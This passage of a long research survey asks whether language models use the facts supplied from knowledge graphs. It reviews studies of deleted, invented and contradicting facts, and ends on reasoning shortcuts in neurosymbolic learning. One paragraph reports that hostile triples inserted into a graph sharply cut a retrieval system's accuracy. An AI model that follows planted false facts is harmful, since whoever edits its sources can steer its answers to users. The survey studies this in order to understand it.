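| 20% of triples deleted | 72.2 / 53.2 | 41.6 / 46.1 | 50.9 / 33.8 |
| One path broken per question | 65.4 / 53.0 | 38.3 / 44.6 | 49.4 / 33.6 |
| No retrieval | 50.5 / 35.4 | 34.6 / 34.4 | 29.7 / 14.9 |

(The paper also prints relative losses, and a few of those for ToG are wrong. The fall from 44.2% to 41.6% is a loss of 5.8%, not 3.4%.)

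All three systems did much better with a graph, even a damaged one, than without one. The losses from random deletion look roughly as large as expected for systems that use particular facts, although Zhou and colleagues describe the systems as highly sensitive to missing knowledge. If each correct answer depended on one triple with no substitute, deleting a fifth of the graph would remove about a fifth of the benefit of retrieval. On WebQSP, RoG lost 17% of that benefit, ToG 27% and G-Retriever 11%.

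Breaking a path did more damage on WebQSP, where it removed 43%, 62% and 17% of the benefit respectively. So the location of a missing fact matters, which it would not if the retrieved facts helped only by making the prompt longer.

Zhou and colleagues regard the losses as a reasoning failure, because other paths to the answer often remained. After they deleted the fact that Justin Bieber's nationality is Canadian, no system named the country where he was born, although the graph still contained the facts that he was born in London and that London is in Canada. RoG answered "London" and G-Retriever answered "Ontario".

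These answers are wrong, but they suggest that the systems were following the graph. Bieber's nationality was almost certainly in the language models' training data, so an answer from memory would probably have been "Canada". The systems failed to combine two supplied facts into one answer.

However, the deletion tests don't isolate how the language model reads facts. If an edge is missing, ToG's search may never reach the answer, so the language model has nothing relevant to read. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that some deleted facts could not be inferred from the rest of the graph, so even a perfect reasoner would lose accuracy.

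Later benchmarks address this last problem. *GR-Agent* (2025) describes a method that removes the direct facts only when another path to the answer remains. Existing systems still did worse with those facts removed. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, introduced the BRINK benchmark for the same purpose. They found that current systems have limited ability to reason when facts are missing and often rely instead on what the language model has memorized.

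An incomplete graph can be worse than none. In *Generate-on-Graph*'s (2024) experiments with GPT-3.5, ToG scored lower with a 40% incomplete graph than the language model did without a graph. Directing a model to search for evidence can apparently keep it from giving a correct answer it would otherwise give, much as Canedo's strict instruction did.

### Which missing facts matter

To remove retrieval from the picture, one can put the damaged subgraph straight into the prompt. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MissDiag*, did this with four language models, as part of a comparison of 13 systems on 1,050 questions. In each condition they deleted up to 30% of the facts supplied with a question, but they varied which facts went first:

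- *Random:* any facts.
- *Source-side:* facts that involve an entity in the question but not the answer.
- *Relation-level:* facts with the most common relation, then those with the next most common.
- *Answer-side:* facts that involve the answer, then those one step away from it.

The table shows F1 in percent with all facts present, and the points lost in each condition.

| | All facts | Random | Source-side | Relation-level | Answer-side |
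|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.3 | 11.1 | 3.0 | 7.4 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90.0 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.4 | 6.1 | −0.5 | 4.0 | 15.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 81.2 | 5.4 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 13.3 |

Answer-side deletion lowered the scores of all 13 systems the most, by between 10.3 and 21.3 points. The pattern also held when Wang, Dong and colleagues accepted answers that matched in meaning but not in wording. The conditions share the same limit on deletions, so the number of facts can't easily explain a gap this large, which indicates that the models depended on the content of the prompt.

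However, the result doesn't show that the models use the relations. Deleting the facts around the answer can also delete the answer's name from the prompt, which would hurt even a model that ignored the relations and picked a plausible entity from the prompt. The result is therefore compatible with Okonkwo and Arpinar's view that models mostly use entities. Swapping the relations in the facts around the answer while keeping the names in place would test the two explanations against each other.

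The small losses from source-side deletion are also hard to interpret. Some systems improved after it, including NSM, an older model trained for graph question answering, which gained 24.1 points. Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that facts near the question can be distracting. But their method uses the correct answer to decide which facts to protect from deletion, so the remaining facts are more likely to involve the answer, which makes guessing easier and could hide a real loss.

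The comparison does not include a version of the prompt with no facts. The four language models still had F1 scores between 64 and 73 after answer-side deletion, and some of those answers may have come from the remaining facts and others from memory.

### Earlier evidence that models cope with noisy facts

Dai, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *Counter-intuitive*, found more favourable results when they gave facts from Wikidata to ChatGPT and to Vicuna, an open model with versions of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Unordered triples worked best, although the researchers had expected fluent prose to work better than raw triples because language models learn mainly from prose. On 2,000 questions from the LC-QuAD 2.0 benchmark, ChatGPT answered 16.4% correctly without facts, 21.1% with the facts as fluent text and 50.8% with the facts as an unordered list of triples.

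The prose came from a text-generation program that may have garbled some facts, so Dai and colleagues ran a second comparison with 800 Wikipedia documents and the triples annotators extracted from them. ChatGPT answered 73.4% of single-fact questions from the triples and 25.3% from the original text. When a question required two facts, those figures fell to 19.9% and 14.3%. ChatGPT could usually look up a triple but was poor at combining triples, a failure similar to the one in the Bieber example. A revised version of the paper, *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought* (2024), likewise found that models do better with unordered structured data than with fluent text.

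Dai and colleagues also added neighbouring facts to each subgraph and then deleted between 10% and 90% of its entities or replaced them with irrelevant ones. In another version, they removed every path from the question to the answer. The table gives ChatGPT's accuracy in percent on LC-QuAD 2.0 and KQAPro, another set of 2,000 questions.

| | LC-QuAD 2.0 | KQAPro |
|---|---|---|
| No facts | 16.4 | 15.8 |
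| Enlarged subgraph | 50.6 | 54.0 |
| 50% of entities deleted | 40.8 | 41.0 |
| 50% of entities replaced | 40.3 | 41.3 |
| 90% of entities deleted | 19.2 | 19.9 |
| 90% of entities replaced | 17.6 | 19.8 |
| All paths to the answer removed | 27.5 | 30.1 |

With half the entities replaced, ChatGPT kept about 70% of the benefit of the facts. False entries lowered its accuracy barely more than missing ones did, so irrelevant names did not easily mislead it. Its accuracy still fell steadily as the damage increased, which would not have happened if it had ignored the facts. If it had relied on every false fact, it would probably have done worse than it did with no facts.

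In the last row, about a third of the benefit survived on each benchmark, which is odd because the supplied facts no longer led to the answer. Dai and colleagues suggest that related facts help the model recall knowledge it already has. A simpler possibility is that the list of Wikidata triples showed the model the expected style of name, which would have helped because the researchers marked an answer correct if its spelling was close enough to the reference answer.

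The scores for Vicuna-7B make me suspect that something of this kind happened. On a third benchmark, QALD-7, its accuracy rose from 14.4% without facts to 53.7% with facts that could not lead to the answer. The 13-billion-parameter version scored 60.8% without facts. It seems unlikely that loosely related triples helped the smaller model recall so much knowledge. It may have given badly formed answers until it could use the triples as examples of what an answer looked like. Only 64 QALD-7 questions met the study's requirements, but a 39-point rise is too large to be explained by the small sample.

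Dai and colleagues also concluded that larger models are less robust. With 90% of entities deleted on LC-QuAD 2.0, ChatGPT's accuracy fell by 31 points, Vicuna-13B's by 25 and Vicuna-7B's by 20. But the larger models started with higher accuracy, and as a share of that accuracy the losses were similar, at 62%, 57% and 60%. These results don't support Okonkwo and Arpinar's claim that larger models rely less on the supplied knowledge, though Dai and colleagues altered entities and did not test relations separately.

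### When the prompt conflicts with memory

No one appears to have repeated the relation swap on the leading models of 2026. Even *MissDiag*, from August 2026, used language models released in 2024 or earlier. Results varied by model in the hypothesis-generation experiment described earlier, so Okonkwo and Arpinar's results may not hold for newer models.

Some recent work studies when models accept a supplied fact, rather than whether they do so in general. *When Do LLMs Listen?* (Ghanbari and Dividino, 2026) examines how a model's confidence relates to whether it uses, ignores or resists facts from a knowledge graph in multiple-choice questions. This refinement is sensible because it is reasonable for a model to give less weight to a fact that contradicts an answer in which it has high confidence.

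A model's response should also depend on how implausible the false fact is. *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (Dell'Oro, 2026) uses four increasingly altered versions of a graph, with labels such as "slight", "significant" and "comical". This graded design is more informative than a random swap, which mixes believable errors with nonsense such as a genre listed as an actor. If a model follows a slight change but rejects a comical one, its answers depend on both the facts it is given and how plausible they are.

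Another approach makes the model's memory less useful. *Improving LLM's Attachment to External Knowledge In Dialogue Generation Tasks* (2025) studied the same kind of dialogue as Okonkwo and Arpinar's talk and found that language models often rely on internal knowledge even when the retrieved graph is perfect. Anonymizing the entities made the responses adhere more closely to the graph. If the prompt no longer names Iron Man or Robert Downey Jr., the model can't easily recall who starred in the film, and the relation is one of the few clues left.

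## Supplying facts the model has not learned

Anonymizing the entities in a prompt makes it hard for a model to recall facts about them. A more direct approach is to supply facts the model has never seen.

If a model has already learned a fact, a correct answer doesn't show whether it came from training or from the prompt. An invented fact can't come from training, so a model that performs at chance without the fact and answers correctly with it must have taken something from the prompt.

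Later models can learn facts that were new when a benchmark was released. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MuSiQue, a 2021 question set meant to be unanswerable without the accompanying texts. Llama-3.3-70B now reaches an F1 of over 26% on it without any texts.

### Familiar and invented medical facts

A study in *Nature Medicine* found that general-purpose language models did better on medical benchmarks than clinical tools that retrieve documents. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) followed it up in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*. They asked whether retrieval from a knowledge graph would help where document retrieval had not, and compared familiar facts with invented ones.

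The test with familiar facts used PrimeKG, a public graph of drugs, diseases, genes and phenotypes (observable traits such as symptoms). The questions came from MedQA, a multiple-choice benchmark in the style of the US medical licensing exam. There were two retrieval methods. The simple one searched for entities that resembled the question and added the facts directly linked to them in the graph. In the agent method, GPT-4.1 identified the relevant entities and wrote a database query. If the query failed or returned nothing, GPT-4.1 retried up to twice. Four models then answered the questions using whatever facts were retrieved.

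Mandarapu and Kunkunuru generated a graph of facts about fictional drugs, diseases and phenotypes, and wrote four-option questions that could be answered from it. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | MedQA, no graph | MedQA, simple retrieval | MedQA, agent | Invented facts, no graph | Invented facts, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 71.3 | 69.3 | 72.7 | 23.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 | 22.0 | 100.0 |
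| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 23.3 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 21.3 | 100.0 |

PrimeKG changed accuracy by at most 3.4 points in either direction, which is within the margin of error for samples of 150 to 200 questions. In an earlier pilot with only eight questions, the weakest model gained 25 points and the strongest lost 12.5, which are differences of two questions and one question. This pattern disappeared in the larger sample.

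The invented graph raised every model's accuracy from about chance to nearly perfect. The gain averaged 76.6 points over three versions of the graph, so it doesn't depend on one favorable set of facts.

The two tests differ in their questions as well as in how new the facts are, although Mandarapu and Kunkunuru write that only the newness differs. MedQA questions describe patients and often require a diagnosis, while the invented questions ask for something the graph states outright. GPT-4.1-nano got 29% of the MedQA questions wrong, so it had room to improve. If it lacked facts that PrimeKG supplied, its accuracy should have risen. Either the retrieved facts were not the ones it needed, or its errors had more to do with reasoning than with missing facts. The agent's queries returned something for 82% of the questions, but those results may not have helped.

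### A mixed test

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's mixed test deals with this difference by using the same type of question for both kinds of fact. They put 24 textbook facts about which drug treats which disease and 80 invented facts into one graph. On the textbook facts, all four models scored 100% with or without the graph. On the invented facts, they scored between 22.5% and 32.5% without the graph and 100% with it. A fixed database lookup with no language model also scored 100% on both.

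The gain on invented facts is far too large to be noise. The result for familiar facts is less informative, because a model that already scores 100% can't improve, but it does show that repeating a known fact did no harm. Testing whether a graph helps with partly learned facts would require questions that the model answers correctly perhaps 60% of the time. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru acknowledge that their tests cover only the two extremes.

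The plain lookup's score shows that the task requires little of the answering model. Once the database returns the right rows, a program can answer by finding the option that appears in them, and the answering model may have done the same. GPT-4.1 had to choose the right relation when it wrote the query, but the answering model may not have needed to understand any relation. So the graph clearly contributed, and the pipeline as a whole used what the facts mean, but the test can't show that the answering model did.

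A stricter version would supply two invented facts with different relations, for example that a fictional drug treats one disease and causes another. Both diseases would then be answer options, so the model could not identify the right one by matching names alone.

The gain also doesn't depend on storing the facts as a graph. In another test with 40 invented facts, the models scored 20% without help and 100% both when the source text was in the prompt and when an agent first extracted the facts into a graph. Compared with the text, the graph halved the number of language model calls needed to answer 80 questions, from 80 to 40, because the system could reuse the facts it had extracted.

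Both researchers list an affiliation with Samyama, which makes the graph engine used in these tests. Their advice to use graphs for private and recent data suits a company that sells such an engine, although they also prominently reported the null result on public data. They have not yet shown the same gain on a real private medical graph.

### Recent facts that models can guess

Facts that emerged after a model's training seem a natural alternative to invented ones. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tried this with 13 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2026. They asked which drug treats a given condition and gave other recent drugs as the wrong options.

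The models were right about 84% of the time without the graph. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru attribute this to the international naming system for drugs, in which parts of a name indicate the type of drug. For example, a name ending in "-penem" belongs to a family of antibiotics, so it is a good guess for a urinary tract infection. The only drug the models nearly always missed was pivekimab sunirine, which treats a rare blood cancer but has a name that doesn't indicate this. They chose it in one of 12 attempts without the graph, and got it right with the graph.

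Some of these drugs could also have appeared in the models' training data, because drugs usually spend years in clinical trials before approval. That might explain why the models identified tividenofusp alfa as the treatment for Hunter syndrome about 83% of the time, even though Mandarapu and Kunkunuru regard its name as uninformative. Either way, the date of a fact doesn't establish that a model can't produce it unaided, so researchers first have to ask the model without supplying the fact.

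### One world under two sets of names

A model's failure on invented facts is ambiguous, because the reasoning may have been too hard or the model may have lacked background knowledge that it normally relies on. Gu and colleagues separate these explanations by building two versions of the same world.

They took 161,000 connected facts from Wikidata and gave every named entity a fictional name of the same type. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, and Toronto became Metrovale, so the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. They then had a language model write documents from the facts and produced a matching set with the real names. The two sets have the same sentences and the same links between facts, so a question is equally hard in both unless the model can use its memory. Gu and colleagues call the difference the knowledge advantage gap:

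gap = performance with real names − performance with invented names

Six models, including GPT-5-mini and Kimi-K2-Thinking, answered 1,200 questions that each combine at least two facts. Without documents, their F1 was about 20 with real names and close to zero with invented ones, so the difference must come from memory.

Retrieval widened or narrowed the gap depending on how it was done. When a system searched for documents once before answering, accuracy rose in both worlds but more in the real one, and the gap grew by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini. Alternating between searching and reasoning reduced the gap by 5.2 points for GPT-5-mini and 10.3 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the researchers instead gave the models all the necessary documents along with some irrelevant ones, the models were at least as accurate with invented names as with real ones.

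The models could therefore read about unfamiliar entities, and the difficulty was mostly in finding the right documents. The search tool, which uses a language model to index the documents, found fewer of the relevant ones when the names were invented. A graph-based system could have the same problem, since it also has to find facts before a model can read them. However, the documents here are prose, and models can handle triples differently.

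### Facts that contradict what the model learned

Tests with invented names or new drugs do not show what a model does when the prompt contradicts an answer it has learned. In that case, using the prompt and relying on memory lead to different answers.

Canedo replaced each question's facts with those of an unrelated question, under the instruction that lets models add their own knowledge. F1 was 0.551 on questions the models could already answer without a graph, and 0.006 on those they could not. The models evidently answered from memory when the supplied facts were useless. But, as Canedo points out, he did not choose the unrelated facts to contradict the right answer, so the experiment does not test what models do when supplied facts conflict with what they have learned.

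Testing whether a model uses a supplied fact also requires knowing which facts the model has already learned. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) checks this for facts from DBpedia by asking the model three differently worded questions about each fact, with no help. A fact counts as known if the model gets all three right and as unknown if it gets all three wrong. The procedure discards facts with mixed results.

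In *ClashEval*, an influential early study, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) gave six models 1,294 questions with a document for each, and altered the answer in the document by varying amounts. The subjects included drug doses, news, sports records and place names.

All six models favoured correct documents, but they also accepted many false ones. When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, the models adopted the document's answer between 79% and 90% of the time. When the document was wrong and the model's own answer was right, Claude Opus adopted the document's answer 31% of the time, GPT-4o 61% and GPT-3.5 63%. The paper's summary gives a general figure of over 60%, but only GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 reached it.

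Models adopted a false value less often the further it was from the truth. When asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg, although the reference answer was 30 mg. It switched to 45 mg when a document gave that figure, but answered 20 mg again when the document gave 300 mg. A model can therefore use the meaning of a supplied fact even when it rejects the fact, and counting only the cases in which it follows the fact would miss this.

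Wu and colleagues also found that models gave the document's answer more often when they had assigned a low probability to their own. Invented facts are the extreme case, because the model has learned no competing answer.

### False edges in a knowledge graph

*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) is the closest recent test of conflicts with graph facts. Pham Van and Tran took questions from LC-QuAD 2.0 with their facts from Wikidata and changed only the edges that lead to the answer. They removed one of those edges in one version, and in another they replaced the edges with copies that lead to a wrong entity. In the prompt, they allowed the model to use its own knowledge, told it not to follow either source blindly, and let it decline to answer.

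The table covers only questions that each model answered correctly with no facts at all. It gives the percentage of each kind of response.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, edge missing | 66.2 | 2.4 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, edges false | 8.2 | 72.4 | 19.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, edge missing | 68.3 | 5.7 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, edges false | 12.0 | 19.9 | 68.2 |

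The false edges lowered Qwen's accuracy by 58 points and Llama's by 56. A prompt with a missing edge is a useful comparison because it also lacks the true path to the answer. The damage therefore comes from what the false edges add to the prompt.

In response to the conflict, Qwen mostly copied the false answer, while Llama mostly declined to answer. The false edges stopped Llama from giving correct answers it could otherwise have given, so a study that counted only false answers would wrongly conclude that Llama makes little use of its graph.

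Qwen also retained the knowledge. Pham Van and Tran built a system that first has the model write out its own knowledge about each supplied fact, then weighs that text against the graph. With this system, Qwen answered 67.0% of the same questions correctly despite the false edges, and Llama answered 32.2% correctly.

When a model gives a false answer that is in the prompt and that it would not have given unaided, the answer almost certainly came from the prompt. Copying a falsehood is therefore better evidence that the model uses the supplied knowledge than any correct answer to a familiar question. It is evidence about use of the entity more than the relation, because the false edges keep the original relation and change the entity it points to.

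Qwen resisted implausible false answers less than the results of *ClashEval* would suggest. In 101 of the 675 cases with false edges, the false answer was George Washington, a default in the program that made them. One case, for example, listed him as a child of the Nigerian musician Fela Kuti. Qwen's score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) was −73.3 on the George Washington cases and −61.7 on the rest. However, Pham Van and Tran ran Qwen with its reasoning mode off and did not test the leading models of 2026.

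Other recent studies suggest that the form of the conflict matters. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that models almost always give a false paragraph's answer when the paragraph is coherent and persuasive. But *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) found that models often fall back on memory when they have to combine a false premise with something they know. For example, if a prompt places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and asks which country it is in, the model should combine this premise with its knowledge that Rome is in Italy and answer "Italy". It could fail by answering "France", which ignores the premise, or "Rome", which only repeats it.

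### When following a false fact is a mistake

Whether a model should follow its graph depends on how often the graph is right. Pham Van and Tran award one point for a right answer, take one away for a wrong answer and give nothing for declining. If a share π of the supplied answers is right, the average score of any fixed rule is

*S*(π) = π *S*(1) + (1 − π) *S*(0)

where *S*(1) is its score when the supplied answers are all right and *S*(0) its score when they are all wrong. Plotted against π, this is a straight line.

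With the ordinary prompt, Qwen scored 70.5 on right facts and −63.9 on false ones. GenRead, which ignores the supplied facts and relies on the model's memory, scored 1.2 and −1.5. Using the graph therefore gives a better expected score than ignoring it when π, the share of the graph's answers that are right, is above about 0.47. Most maintained graphs should be well above that level, so a strong tendency to follow supplied facts can be sensible even though it guarantees some bad errors.

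A system that knows π can do better than either rule by adjusting how much it trusts the graph. Pham Van and Tran gave their system the true value of π. With Qwen, it beat the best fixed method by 21 to 26 points when between 10% and 50% of the supplied answers were right. Its advantage almost vanished when nearly all the answers were right, because following the graph was then close to the best policy.

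An average doesn't show how serious each error is. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) took 203 questions about clinical trials and replaced the treatment, in both the question and the trial reports, with substitutes such as nonsense words, household objects and toxic substances. The nine models tested, among them GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, generally drew the same conclusions as they had about the real treatments. A prompt that encouraged scepticism helped only a little. With that prompt, replacing the treatment raised each model's share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average.

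These models did use the supplied evidence, which was text rather than graph facts, and they did what the question asked, since it began "Given these studies". But someone asking whether a treatment works needs to be warned if the treatment is mustard gas, and Mo and colleagues found that the models rarely gave such a warning.

If a model follows false facts, anyone who can edit the graph can also manipulate its answers. Canedo cites an experiment by Zhao and colleagues on RoG, one of the systems that Zhou and colleagues tested with deleted facts. Hostile triples cut RoG's F1 from 70% to 38%. Such an attack needs no suspicious instructions in the prompt, because a false triple looks like any other triple.

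## Why correct rules can be satisfied with wrong concepts

The models discussed so far receive facts as input and can ignore them. A system with an inference layer has to apply its rules, but it can still take a reasoning shortcut, meaning that it reaches the right output using wrong concepts. For example, a self-driving car can stop correctly because its network mistakes a pedestrian for a red light.

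Developers usually train these systems only on inputs and final labels, because annotating every concept in every image is expensive. In a self-driving car, for example, training corrects the network when the car takes the wrong action, but never checks whether the network's "pedestrian" output matches the image.

### Defining and counting shortcuts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut by two conditions. The network's concepts fit the training labels as well as any it could learn, and they differ from the true concepts:

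*L*(*p*) = max *L*(*p*′) and *p*(*c* | *x*) ≠ *q*(*c* | *x*)

Here *p* is the network's distribution over the concepts *c* for an input *x*, *q* is the true distribution, and *p*′ is any distribution the network could learn. *L* is the log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability that the system assigns to the correct label. The first condition requires a system with a shortcut to have the best possible training score. This excludes ordinary errors, which more training or more examples could fix.

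In their later introduction to the subject, Marconato and colleagues define the shortcut as a map between concepts. Let *g* be the true concepts in an image, let β be the rules, which turn concepts into a label, and let α be the map from the true concepts to the ones the network predicts. Then α is a shortcut if it alters at least one combination of concepts, if the network is able to learn it, and if

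β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in the training data.

This version leaves out the images, so one can look for shortcuts on paper. To count them, take every map the network could learn, count those that satisfy the equation, and subtract one for the correct map:

number of shortcuts = Σ 1{β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in the training data} − 1, summed over every map α

The term 1{…} equals one if the condition holds and zero if it doesn't. The theorem in the 2023 paper includes the correct map in its total, and the later introduction subtracts it. (The introduction then states that a task has shortcuts when the result is greater than 1. After the subtraction, any result above 0 is enough.)

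The count depends on several assumptions:

- The input determines the true concepts. This fails if a parked van hides a pedestrian from the camera.
- The true concepts determine the label. This fails if the labels come from human drivers who act differently in the same situation.
- The rules are correct, and the system has the right list of concepts.
- The training data is unlimited and the system fits it perfectly.
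- The network can learn any map, unless the sum leaves some out because of the network's design.

The count also includes only deterministic shortcuts, which always map the same true concepts to the same predicted ones. A network can instead divide its probability among several such maps, so if at least two maps fit, there can be infinitely many mixtures.

### A worked example with digits

A standard test for these systems is to add two handwritten digits. The network reads each image, the inference layer adds the two values, and training supplies only the sum. Suppose the training data consists of many images of just four pairs:

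- (0, 6), with sum 6
- (2, 8), with sum 10
- (4, 6), with sum 10
- (4, 8), with sum 12

One network reads the images one at a time and gives each kind of digit a value from 0 to 9. If it gives images of 6 the value *t*, the first pair requires it to read 0 as 6 − *t*, and the third requires it to read 4 as 10 − *t*. The fourth pair then requires it to read 8 as *t* + 2, so the second requires it to read 2 as 8 − *t*. All five values lie between 0 and 9 only if *t* is between 1 and 6, which leaves six possible assignments. The last column shows each assignment's answer for a pair outside the training data.

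| | Reads 0 as | Reads 2 as | Reads 4 as | Reads 6 as | Reads 8 as | Answer for (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t* = 6 (correct) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| *t* = 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| *t* = 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| *t* = 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| *t* = 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| *t* = 1 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 12 |

Five of the six assignments are shortcuts. In each, the values for 0, 2 and 4 are too high by some amount, and the values for 6 and 8 are too low by the same amount. Every training pair takes one digit from each group, so the errors cancel. They also cancel for (0, 8) and (2, 6), which are not in the training data, so a model that learned a shortcut would still get a perfect score when tested on those two pairs.

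More images of the same four pairs would not help either, but adding the pair (0, 2), with its sum of 2, would leave only the correct assignment. Removing pairs allows more wrong assignments. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) gives an example with only the pairs (0, 6) and (2, 8), which the system reads as (3, 3) and (5, 5), as in the row for *t* = 3. With only those two pairs, 7 × 9 = 63 assignments fit, and 62 of them are wrong.

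The network's design also affects how many maps fit the training pairs. If the network processed both images together, it could give the same 4 different values depending on the digit next to it. It could then assign each training pair any two values that have the right sum, which allows 7 × 9 × 9 × 7 = 3,969 maps, all but one of them wrong.

The table covers only the five digits that appear in training. The network could give any value to the odd digits, because no training label depends on them. The later definition of a shortcut also includes maps that are wrong only on concepts missing from the training data.

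### Why complete data may not help

In the digit example the training data was incomplete, so it may seem that enough data would always solve the problem. The driving example shows that it doesn't. Its rule covers four situations:

| Pedestrian | Red light | Action |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Go |
| Yes | No | Stop |
| No | Yes | Stop |
| Yes | Yes | Stop |

Suppose the rule is complete and the training data contains all of these situations, correctly labelled. The network must recognise an empty road with no red light, because only that combination leads to "go". But it can classify each of the three "stop" situations as any of the three, and the car will still stop. That allows 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps, of which 26 are shortcuts. One shortcut swaps pedestrians and red lights, and another reports a red light whenever either is present.

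Unlike the wrong digit assignments, these 26 maps give the right action in every possible situation, so no further example of the same task could distinguish them from the correct map.

If *M* combinations of concepts lead to the same label, that label multiplies the number of maps by *M* to the power *M*, so the count grows quickly. If we add a third concept, "green light", which the rule does not use, two combinations lead to "go" and six to "stop", and the number of shortcuts rises to 2² × 6⁶ − 1 = 186,623.

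These figures assume that the network can learn any map. In the two-concept version, only the correct map would remain if the "pedestrian" output could depend only on whether there was a pedestrian, and the "red light" output only on the light. But a network that takes the whole image as input is not guaranteed to keep the two separate.

Even that restriction is not always enough. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, the label is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. With complete data and no restriction on the network, this task has 15 shortcuts. If the network has to read each bit separately and in the same way, one shortcut remains, in which it reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

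Switching to another way of applying the rules does not help either. When the network is certain of its concepts, all the main designs give the same label for them. Probabilistic inference layers, fuzzy logic (which works with degrees of truth) and Semantic Loss (which applies the rules only during training) therefore have the same deterministic shortcuts.

The designs can differ when the network is uncertain. Suppose it is shown a pedestrian and divides its probability equally between "pedestrian only" and "red light only". Both mean "stop", so the car stops with probability 1 and the training score is perfect. But many systems predict each concept independently. If such a system gives each concept a probability of 0.5, it also gives a probability of 0.25 to neither being present, so the car stops with probability 0.75, which training would penalise. Independent predictions therefore exclude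 some mixtures of shortcuts, but not the deterministic shortcuts themselves.

### What goes wrong when concepts are wrong

Shortcuts don't matter if the only aim is to make the car stop and go correctly under the original rule. Marconato and colleagues state that a shortcut changes neither accuracy nor compliance with the rules. Shortcuts cause problems when someone uses the concepts for another purpose.

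In the 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues imagine reusing the network in an ambulance, with an added rule that lets the ambulance ignore red lights in an emergency. If the network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance will drive on when people are in the road, even though the system has again followed its rules exactly.

Formal verification has a similar weakness. Engineers may try to prove that a car always stops for pedestrians, but they have to rely on a trained network to define "pedestrian". If that network has learned the wrong concept, the proof does not show that the car stops for actual pedestrians.

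Wrong concepts can also make a model's explanations false. A car that stops for a pedestrian might report that it stopped for a red light. This explanation is faithful in one sense, because the symbol "red light" did trigger the rule, but anyone who looked at the image would see that there was no red light. If the image contained both a pedestrian and a red light, the same explanation would look correct.

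This makes it harder to say whether a model uses its symbolic knowledge. Changing the rules changes the system's answers, and its output depends on the rules' logical form. But the developers wrote a rule about pedestrians, and the system applies it to whatever its "pedestrian" output detects. As with the relation labels exchanged before training, the symbol no longer means what a reader would expect.

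### Shortcuts as symmetries

In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) treat the search for shortcuts as a constraint satisfaction problem. A mapping assigns a concept label to each of the network's outputs, and it is valid if it meets every condition set by the rules and the training labels. Any valid mapping other than the intended one is a shortcut.

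Their first example has four outputs, which should have the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. The first and last outputs must add up to 3, and so must the two middle ones. If each value can appear only once, eight mappings are valid. Exchanging 1 and 2 turns every valid mapping into another valid one. For example, it turns the intended mapping (0, 1, 2, 3) into (0, 2, 1, 3). A relabelling with this property is called a symmetry of the problem.

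Fixing the second output at 1 leaves only two of the eight mappings. (The introduction to the paper gives four, but the worked solution in its appendix and a direct count both give two.)

The main theorem is that a task can be free of shortcuts only if no exchange of two concept values turns a valid mapping into another valid one. Takemura and colleagues call this condition *discrimination*. The theorem applies when there are as many outputs as concepts, each output has a different concept, and the intended mapping meets all the conditions.

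The proof is short. If the intended mapping is the only valid one, exchanging two of its values produces a different mapping, which therefore can't be valid. So the theorem adds little to the definition, but it gives developers a quick test. If they can exchange two concepts without breaking a rule, as with pedestrians and red lights, the task has a shortcut.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a task is safe. Takemura and colleagues show this with three outputs that should have the values 0, 1 and 2. The second output must be one more than the first, and the third one more than the second, with 0 following 2. Exchanging any two values breaks a condition. But moving every value one step forward gives (1, 2, 0), a second step gives (2, 0, 1), and both meet the conditions.

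This example also shows that one can't rule out shortcuts by checking that all the outputs are linked. In the four-output example, the two conditions have no output in common, so one can rearrange each pair separately. In the circular example, all the outputs are linked, but two shortcuts remain. The digit pairs above are also linked, in a chain from 0 to 6, 4, 8 and 2.

Removing all symmetries would not guarantee a unique solution either. A relabelling may turn one valid mapping into another but make some other valid mapping invalid, in which case it is not a symmetry of the whole problem. Looking for symmetries therefore helps to find many shortcuts, but not all of them. Takemura and colleagues leave open which conditions would guarantee a unique solution.

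### Counting shortcuts in benchmark tasks

Takemura and colleagues also wrote a program that searches for valid mappings directly. They ran it on eight benchmark tasks, with and without the requirement that each concept appear only once.

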